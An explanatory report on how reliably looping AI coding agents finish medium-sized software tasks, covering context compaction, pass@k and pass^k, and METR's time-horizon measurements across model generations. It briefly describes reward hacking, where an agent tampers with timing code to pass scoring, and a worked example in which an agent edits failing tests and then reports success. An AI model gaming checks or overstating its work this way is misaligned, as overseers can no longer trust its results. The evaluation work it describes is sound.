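# How reliably AI agents working in loops finish medium-sized software tasks, and how this has changed across model generations

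## What a looping agent is and what reliability means

A looping agent is a language model that acts through tools, reads the result of each action and acts again, without human direction, until it stops. A language model on its own only produces text in reply to text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and gives the model the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM means large language model.

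Programming is one of the main uses of such agents. With a plain chatbot, a programmer has to paste in a question, copy the answer into a file, run it and paste back the error message. An agent does the copying and running, so a person can hand over a whole job and come back later to a completed change, though sometimes the change only looks complete. How often the agent finishes the job depends on the model, the software around it and the size of the job.

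### One job, followed through the loop

Suppose a few customers are slowing down a web service by sending it thousands of requests a minute. An engineer asks an agent to add rate limiting, so that the service refuses any requests beyond a hundred a minute from each customer and returns an error code. The agent would work through the job in the steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

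First the software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains general instructions, a description of the available tools, the folders that the agent may change and, at the end, the engineer's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a list of the project's files. The software runs that command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The next reply is a tool call to open the file that all incoming requests pass through, and the software adds that file's contents to the prompt too.

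After five or six calls, the prompt contains enough of the project for the model to write the limiter. One search showed that the service runs on four machines. A separate counter in each machine's memory would let a customer make four hundred requests a minute, so the model puts the counter in the shared database. It then runs the project's tests, and two fail because they send several hundred requests in a few seconds under one customer's name. The error output goes into the prompt like any other result. In the next call, the model changes those tests to use several customers, and in the call after that it runs them again and they pass. The model then replies that rate limiting is in place, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool request.

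Codex's only rule for stopping is that control returns to the user when the model sends a message without a tool call. That message may report success or ask a question, and the rule doesn't test whether the work is right. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The new limiter could have a similar problem. If it counts requests by the clock minute, a customer can send a hundred just before a new minute starts and a hundred more just after. If no test covers that case, the agent's closing message will be the same whether or not the limiter has this flaw.

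The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the tools, memory, limits and stopping rule, all of which vary between harnesses. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten openly available models in a harness where the model had to call a tool named "finish" to end its work. If the model sent a plain message without a tool call, which would have ended the job in Codex, the harness sent a corrective prompt, up to three times. It also stopped any agent that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. The same model can therefore finish a job in one harness and fail it in another, so a success rate always measures the model and harness together. Anthropic says the same of its own tests.

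A run, also called a "trial" or "episode", is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. Language models usually produce text with some randomness, so two runs that start from identical files can take different steps and end differently.

### When a run outgrows the context window

Every call in the loop sends the whole history again. If each step adds about the same amount of text, the twentieth call sends about twenty times as much text as the first, and the total sent over a run grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin acknowledges this and describes the usual remedy, caching, in which the provider reuses its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation, though the prompt remains just as long.

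Length matters because each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can consider at once. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up space in it. Developers measure the window in tokens, fragments of text that average about four characters in English. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a window of one million tokens for its current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output.

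If the harness does nothing about a growing prompt, the run is cut short. Anthropic's servers reject a request whose input is larger than the window, and on recent models a reply stops when it reaches the limit. The rate-limiting job could then end with a half-edited file on disk and no closing message.

Most harnesses use compaction earlier, replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. Codex users at first had to type a command to do this; Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues from that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose a detail whose importance shows only later. In the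 example, an agent that lost the fact that the service runs on four machines could later move the counter back into local memory to simplify the code, and every test run on a single machine would still pass.

It helps to compact well before the limit, because a model's ability to recall what is in its window declines as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual and offers two causes: the model has to relate every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, and its training contained more short texts than long ones. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* therefore recommends compaction to improve replies as well as to save space. Instead of compacting, a harness can delete old tool results, have the agent keep notes in a file, or pass part of the work to a second agent with an empty window, which returns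 only a short report. It can also restart the agent with a fresh context for each piece of the job and keep progress in the project's files, as Osmani (2026) recommends in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*.

### The size of a task

A task's size is usually measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. In this report, a medium-sized task is software work that would take such a person between half an hour and one working day. In examples from Khanal and colleagues, fixing a bug in a single function takes up to five minutes, and adding simple rate limiting takes five to thirty minutes, a range they themselves label "medium". Adding a login system based on signed tokens to many parts of a service takes half an hour to two hours, and moving a larger program from Python 2 to Python 3 takes two hours or more. The limiter in the example, with its four machines and failing tests, would more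 plausibly take an hour than ten minutes, which puts it near the lower end of this report's medium range.

Projects that take weeks are beyond the upper end of medium-sized tasks, and they differ in more than length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, treats a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Most work that takes people months also requires them to collaborate, as METR (2026) notes in discussing the limits of its method, whereas its test tasks are self-contained.

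A task's length also depends on whose time is counted. Someone who wrote the web service might add the limiter in a third of the time a newcomer needs. METR advises reading its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no knowledge of the project.

Human time is easy to confuse with the agent's running time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions. They look up less and often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. But an agent that has run for ten hours has not necessarily done ten hours' worth of human work, since it may have spent nine of them repeating a failed fix. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the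 time, so it doesn't limit how long an agent can keep working.

The number of steps, a third quantity, does not closely follow human time either. In pilot tests by Khanal and colleagues, software tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes required about 15 to 25 tool calls, while document-processing tasks of the same human length required only 4 to 8. The document tasks needed fewer calls because a script can convert in one step what a person reads and retypes slowly. Comparisons by human time are therefore safest within one kind of work.

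The step counts also suggest when an agent might overfill its context window. The harness in that study passed on at most 4,000 characters of each tool result, about 1,000 tokens, and capped each reply at 2,048 tokens. Within these limits, 25 calls would add fewer than 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of a million-token window. Agents in ordinary use read longer files and print longer logs, so they can use several times as many tokens, but a one-hour task should usually fit. Overflow is a concern for tasks closer to a full day, and for runs that go wrong and make hundreds of calls.

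### Capability and reliability

An agent that adds the limiter correctly today may fail at it tomorrow from the same starting files. Capability is whether it can do the job in a single attempt; reliability is whether it does the job every time. Three measures separate the two. Let p be the probability that one run of a task succeeds, and suppose that the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Then:

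- pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds, is p.
- pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed, is pᵏ.

If an agent with a pass@1 of 0.8 attempts the same job three times, the probability that all three runs succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%. The probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so at least one succeeds about 99% of the time. The gap between these two measures widens as the number of runs, k, grows.

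| pass@1 | at least one of 3 runs succeeds | all 3 runs succeed | all 10 runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| 98% | over 99.99% | 94.1% | 81.7% |

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the measure pass^k. OpenAI's GPT-4o handled about 61% of the retail requests in a single run but only about 25% in all of eight runs. Raising 61% to the eighth power gives about 2%. The real result is higher partly because some tasks are easy every time and others are hard every time.

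Nobody knows p in advance, so testers estimate it from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, six runs can form twenty groups of three. If four of the runs succeed, four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20%. Cubing the observed success rate of two thirds would give about 30%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The estimate of pass@3 from the same six runs is 100%, because with only two failures every group of three includes a success. Six runs of one task give only a very rough estimate, so testers average over many tasks.

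The right measure depends on what happens after the agent stops. If a checker can distinguish good runs from bad ones, the user can start several runs and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the right measure. Software is unusually well suited to this because automatic tests can do the checking. At a pass@1 of 0.8, a user who repeats the job until a run passes needs 1.25 runs on average, and even at 0.2 the average is only five. But extra runs don't help if the checker misses the error. Tests that don't cover the turn of the minute, for example, will pass the faulty limiter as readily as a sound one.

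If nobody checks the results, extra runs don't help, because there is no way to choose among them. The chance that a single job is right is pass@1, and the chance that a whole series is right follows pass^k. An engineer who has an agent update a program's dependencies every night, and installs the result unread, needs every run to succeed. At 80% per run, ten nights in a row go well about one time in nine. According to METR, some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Even at 98%, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is nearly one in five.

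## How METR measures the length of task an agent can finish

An agent that nearly always finishes ten-minute tasks may rarely finish ten-hour ones, so pass@1 means little without the length of the task. METR gives an agent a large set of tasks, times skilled people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a chosen success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks and revised parts of the calculation.

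### The tasks

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of these, 157 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which contains software, machine-learning and security problems that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Five are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, which METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote these so that it could also measure models from before 2023.

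One three-second task is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent receives example files in two data formats, works out the rules that connect them and writes a program to convert one into the other. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming to make it thirty times faster. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks that could be worth paying for on their own take around one hour.

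A program scores the result of every task. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private, which makes it less likely that the solutions were in a model's training data.

### The human times

METR pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the tasks and records how long they take. They have about five years of experience on average, usually get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and try to finish as quickly as they can. For the original suite, they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

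METR bases a task's length only on the time taken in successful human attempts. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded, so an agent with a 50% success rate is not being compared with people who always finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for the failed human attempts would raise agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

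METR combines the times from people's successful attempts using a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. One slow person shifts this less than an ordinary average. If three people need 30, 40 and 180 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 216,000, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 83. The geometric mean also suits the curve fit, which uses the logarithm of human time, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the individual times.

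People typically made about four attempts at each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

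In a note on the method's weak points, METR compared estimated and measured times for tasks that had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at two hours could therefore take anywhere from half an hour to eight hours, which is the whole range of medium-sized tasks. Single timed attempts were only somewhat more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three, though combining several attempts reduces the error.

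### Running and scoring the agent

METR measures the horizon of a model in a particular harness, so it first has to choose the harness. Staff try the new model on a small development set of tasks with harnesses such as Claude Code, Codex or a simpler loop, and fix failures that come from the setup. For example, if the model kept sending commands in a format the harness could not read, they could adjust the harness. The score comes from a separate, larger test set, so this tuning can't raise it by fitting the harness to particular test tasks.

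METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute. The move let it check how much the surrounding software affects the results. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and GPT-4o did better in Vivaria by more than chance would explain. On the enlarged suite, o3's two results were almost equal, at 116 and 119 minutes.

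METR launches six independent runs for each task, down from the eight that Kwa and colleagues used. This makes about a thousand runs per model, each with a time limit and a token limit. The runs could in theory finish within a day, but the process usually takes one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Staff also check that the token limit was high enough, since an agent that ran out might have completed the task with more tokens.

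METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have a yes-or-no result. Others produce a score, such as the speed of a program, and METR sets a threshold for passing, so a run that falls just short counts the same as one that achieved nothing. On HCAST tasks, the agent has to reach the score that the human contractors were aiming for. On RE-Bench tasks, it has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

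Automatic scoring allows reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. For example, an agent told to speed up a program might alter the code that measures the time. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle their final scores. METR also revises the tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 changed 53 of the original 170 and removed 15, mostly because a description was confusing, the task was easy to game or the scoring program had errors.

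### From runs to a curve

The runs give a success rate for each task. If an agent passes four of six runs on the 56-minute conversion task, for example, its success rate there is 67%. METR then assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, as the logarithm of human time increases:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h50)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, P(t) is the predicted probability that one run succeeds, h50 is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h50, the ratio t / h50 is 1, so P(t) is one half for any value of b. Time is on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight.

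The role of b is easier to see in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

P / (1 − P) = (h50 / t)^b

Doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^b. If b is 1, each doubling halves the odds. If b is smaller, the odds fall more slowly.

METR chooses the values of h50 and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because the suite contains families of similar tasks, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore has four times the influence of a task that stands alone, instead of sixteen times. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and runs at random, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the confidence interval.

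Anyone who knows two horizons can recover b. At the 80% horizon, h80, the odds of success are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so 4 = (h50 / h80)^b, and therefore:

b = ln 4 / ln(h50 / h80)

In August 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays these figures from METR's report. The ratio of the two horizons is 5.48, so the exponent b is ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.81. The predicted success rate on a one-hour task is therefore 1 / (1 + (60 / 137)^0.81), or 66%. The prediction falls to 39% at four hours and 26% at eight hours.

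The same calculation works for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. That March, METR corrected an error in the curve fit and put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Adjusted for errors in the human times, its 80% horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes. This was 9% above the unadjusted value, which must have been about 70 minutes. The ratio of 719 to 70 gives a b of about 0.6.

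| Human time for the task | GPT-5, predicted success | Claude Opus 4.6, predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 78% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 56% |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because the GPT-5 figures come from the smaller original suite and the uncorrected fit. METR later raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes on the enlarged suite. Even so, the table shows that a much longer horizon can come with only a modest gain on shorter tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than five times METR's first estimate for GPT-5, but its predicted failure rate on one-hour tasks is still 19%, compared with 34% for GPT-5.

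### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Rearranging the formula gives h80 = h50 × (1/4)^(1/b), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The ratio is between a fifth and a sixth for GPT-5, and about a tenth for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth in the models they tested.

The curve is this flat partly because tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ widely in difficulty for an agent. An agent with a two-hour horizon will fail some twenty-minute tasks and pass some eight-hour ones, so its average success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. It reaches 80% success only on much shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a 25-minute horizon like GPT-5's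 is also hard to estimate precisely.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve further. If a task takes people two hours but METR lists it at twenty minutes, the agent's failures on it count as failures on a short task.

The fitting method adds to this, because it heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. METR scores the curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, so a failed run is penalised ten times as heavily where the curve predicted 99.9% success as where it predicted 50%. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

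Errors in human times affect predictions for medium-sized tasks less than they affect the horizons, at least for the shorter tasks. METR's adjustment for these errors cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises the slope b to about 0.77. The model's predicted success rate changes from 81% to 83% on one-hour tasks and from 56% to 49% on eight-hour tasks. METR warns against putting much weight on the adjusted figures because the size of the errors is uncertain.

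Some users need a success rate far above 80%, but METR publishes no 99% horizon. The formula for one would be h50 × (1/99)^(1/b), but the result is too unreliable to use because, that far from the middle of the curve, a small error in b changes it many times over. The formula gives about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, which would make the newer and more capable model the less reliable one.

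Measuring horizons directly at reliability levels above 80% would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which METR says are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably. Broken tasks would also matter much more. If one task in a hundred had a scoring program that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. METR expects horizons at these higher levels to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but it is extrapolating from the two levels it can measure.

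### What the horizon does not mean

An agent with a twelve-hour horizon can still fail shorter tasks, as the failures on half-hour tasks show. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent runs or predict its chance of success on a particular task. A predicted success rate of 66% at one hour is an average over many one-hour tasks, some of which the agent passes every time and others never.

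If GPT-5's horizon doubled and b stayed at 0.81, its predicted success rate on one-hour tasks would rise from 66% to 78%. That would cut its failures by about a third rather than half.

The time horizon depends heavily on whose working time it counts. METR uses the times of people new to the code, and Kwa and colleagues tested how much this affects the numbers on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would suggest. At those ratios, a task at the edge of a two-hour horizon would take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes. A team that puts its own time estimates into the curve will therefore expect too much of the agent.

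METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, which much paid work lacks, so an eight-hour horizon does not measure how much of a job an agent can take over, even in software engineering. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messier, such as limited resources, novelty or surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. In transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for information they had not been given. The rate-limiting example requires a little of this searching, since the engineer's request leaves out that the service runs on four machines.

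METR measures the time horizon only on software engineering, machine learning and security tasks. It found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

By early 2026, METR's suite had too few hard tasks to measure the best agents precisely. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and none of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 was longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight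 hours at least some of the time. With so few tasks beyond the agent's reach, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls below 50%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR responded in November 2026 with a new version of the suite (TH2), which it used in a wider assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

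The lengths of the added long tasks are estimates. Timing people on tasks this long is very expensive. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and four attempts at each of sixteen such tasks would take about as many hours as all of METR's original timing. Many of those attempts would probably fail and yield no time. Estimating avoids this expense, but METR could measure the factor-of-four error in its earlier estimates only because people had also completed those tasks. If nobody has completed a task, there is no measured time to check its estimate against.

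Open-ended work raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. The November assessment included tasks that call for judgment, and people scored some of the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

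## How the time horizon has grown from one model to the next

The 50% time horizon grew from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released almost three years later. The table lists METR's 50% horizons for these two models and several others, all on the enlarged Time Horizon 1.1 suite, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

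| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes* |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes* |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 2 hours* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes (5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55 hours) |

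*METR calculated these values before it corrected its curve fit in March 2026.

The correction was needed because METR's software penalized steep curves. It scored each curve on how well it matched the passes and failures, then subtracted a term that grew with the square of the slope b, so it chose flatter curves than the data supported. A strong model passes most of the suite, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

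The table tracks the leading models, and many other releases had shorter horizons. On the original suite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 113 minutes, although it came out after GPT-5, which had 137. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of 39 minutes when o3 already had about 90, according to figures commenters collected in tdko's thread. METR warns that it does not measure every notable model. When it enlarged the suite, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that were far behind the leaders. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

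### Doubling times

METR summarises the growth as a doubling time, which is how many months the leading models' time horizon takes to double. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put it at about seven months for the period since 2019. By early 2026, METR's chart showed a doubling about every four months, the figure Newsroom America gives for the original plot. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that the November 2026 update shortened the doubling time again, to roughly 3.6 months.

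In two years, a one-hour time horizon grows to about 11 hours if it doubles every seven months, 64 hours if it doubles every four months, and just over 100 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Anyone can check the pace between two models. If they came out m months apart and their horizons are h₁ and h₂, then:

doubling time = m × ln 2 / ln(h₂ / h₁)

The time horizon grew thirtyfold in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, doubling every 5.1 months on average, although Claude 3 Opus came out a year after GPT-4 and had the same four-minute horizon. Growth was faster from o3 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon grew sixfold in just under ten months, doubling every 3.7 months.

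Other measures also show faster progress in programming. The research group Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, because programs can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test and may have missed an acceleration.

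Researchers also disagree about whether the time horizon grows exponentially. METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. Jonas Moss argued in February 2026, in a post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, that METR's data can't be used to tell possible trajectories apart. METR's point about ceilings partly supports his argument, because a good exponential fit so far is little evidence of when growth might slow.

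### From mostly failing to mostly passing

As the time horizon grew, the usual result on medium-sized tasks changed from failure to success. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of four minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds, which implies success rates of about 18% on half-hour tasks, 12% on one-hour tasks and 3% on eight-hour tasks. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 87%, 81% and 56%.

Results by task length show newer models completing longer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Kwa and colleagues published their paper, passed almost 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours. The blogger shash42 pointed this out in *How to game the METR plot* in December 2025. GPT-5, which is half a year newer, passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

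Opus 4.6 extended this to tasks longer than a working day, though less consistently. Of the 14 such tasks it solved at least some of the time, Cotra counts only four that it solved reliably.

METR measured this growth on its own task suite, where the instructions are clear and a program checks the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on work inside AI companies are much shorter. METR also chooses a harness for each model, so some of the growth may come from better harnesses.

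### How much the newest estimates can move

Mythos Preview has a higher estimated 50% time horizon than Opus 4.6 on METR's old suite, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the suite cannot establish that Mythos Preview's horizon is longer. The suite has so few long tasks that both estimates depend heavily on the fitted curve, and a small change in the curve's slope moves them by many hours.

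METR tested this in March 2026 by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizon under other reasonable choices. The shared-slope figure below is calculated from METR's adjusted value and the percentage change it reported.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| One slope b shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
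| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Four of the 228 problems, all machine-learning problems from RE-Bench, accounted for nearly all of that difference, which was several hours. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs on them, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Seeing the public solutions in training could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program.

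METR also counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, in case some of the long estimates were far too high. This reduced the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some of these models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks cannot explain the whole result.

The lowest value in the table is less than half the standard one. The difference is 1.2 doublings, or a little under five months of progress at four months per doubling. That error is acceptable for a rough estimate of when agents could pass most half-day tasks.

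Comparing Opus 4.6 with o3 cannot settle whether progress has sped up. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes and that of o3 was still about two hours, the doubling time between them was nearly seven months, about the same as in the 2025 paper. Correcting o3's horizon as well would not simply cancel out the correction to Opus 4.6, because METR found that errors in the human task times had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

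METR concluded that most reasonable alternative methods of analysis lower recent 50% time horizons but leave them inside the published intervals. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The blogger shash42 had similarly argued that, in the original suite, estimates for the leading models rested on just 14 tasks. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, but this eased the shortage of tasks only for a while.

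### Errors in the human times

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler examined the human times that METR uses as task lengths and treats as exact. ErnestScribbler let the lengths vary to reflect how few people had attempted a task, how often they failed and how uncertain the expert guesses were, then recalculated the horizons and the trend. Confidence intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

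The doubling time is stable because it depends on the ratio between horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR lists, o3's horizon would rise from two hours to four and Opus 4.6's from twelve to twenty-four, but the newer model's horizon would still be six times the older one's.

An error in the task times would change the doubling time if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task, and two such errors are plausible. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks. An ordinary engineer would then need longer than METR lists, mainly on long tasks, and the true growth would be faster than it looks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and asked METR for it. METR describes an error that would make recent growth look too fast. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, because estimates that are too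 high are more likely to land at the top.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. Their central equation is:

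ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × θ

Here P is the chance that a model succeeds at a task, α is the model's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β sets how strongly difficulty matters. The passes and failures of all 26 models determine θ, so a task that takes people ten minutes can be harder for the models than one that takes people an hour. Nguyen and Fithian then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve instead of a straight line, which they allowed to rise or stay level but not fall.

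The spline rises steadily for very short tasks, is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, and then rises again. A model that passes half of all three-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to pass half of all thirty-minute tasks, but far more to go from thirty minutes to five hours.

In the early part of METR's chart, the time horizon rose from four minutes for Claude 3 Opus to two hours for o3 in only 13 months. This rise exaggerates how much agents improved, because much of it crossed the flat stretch. The new method substantially changed the estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's confidence intervals.

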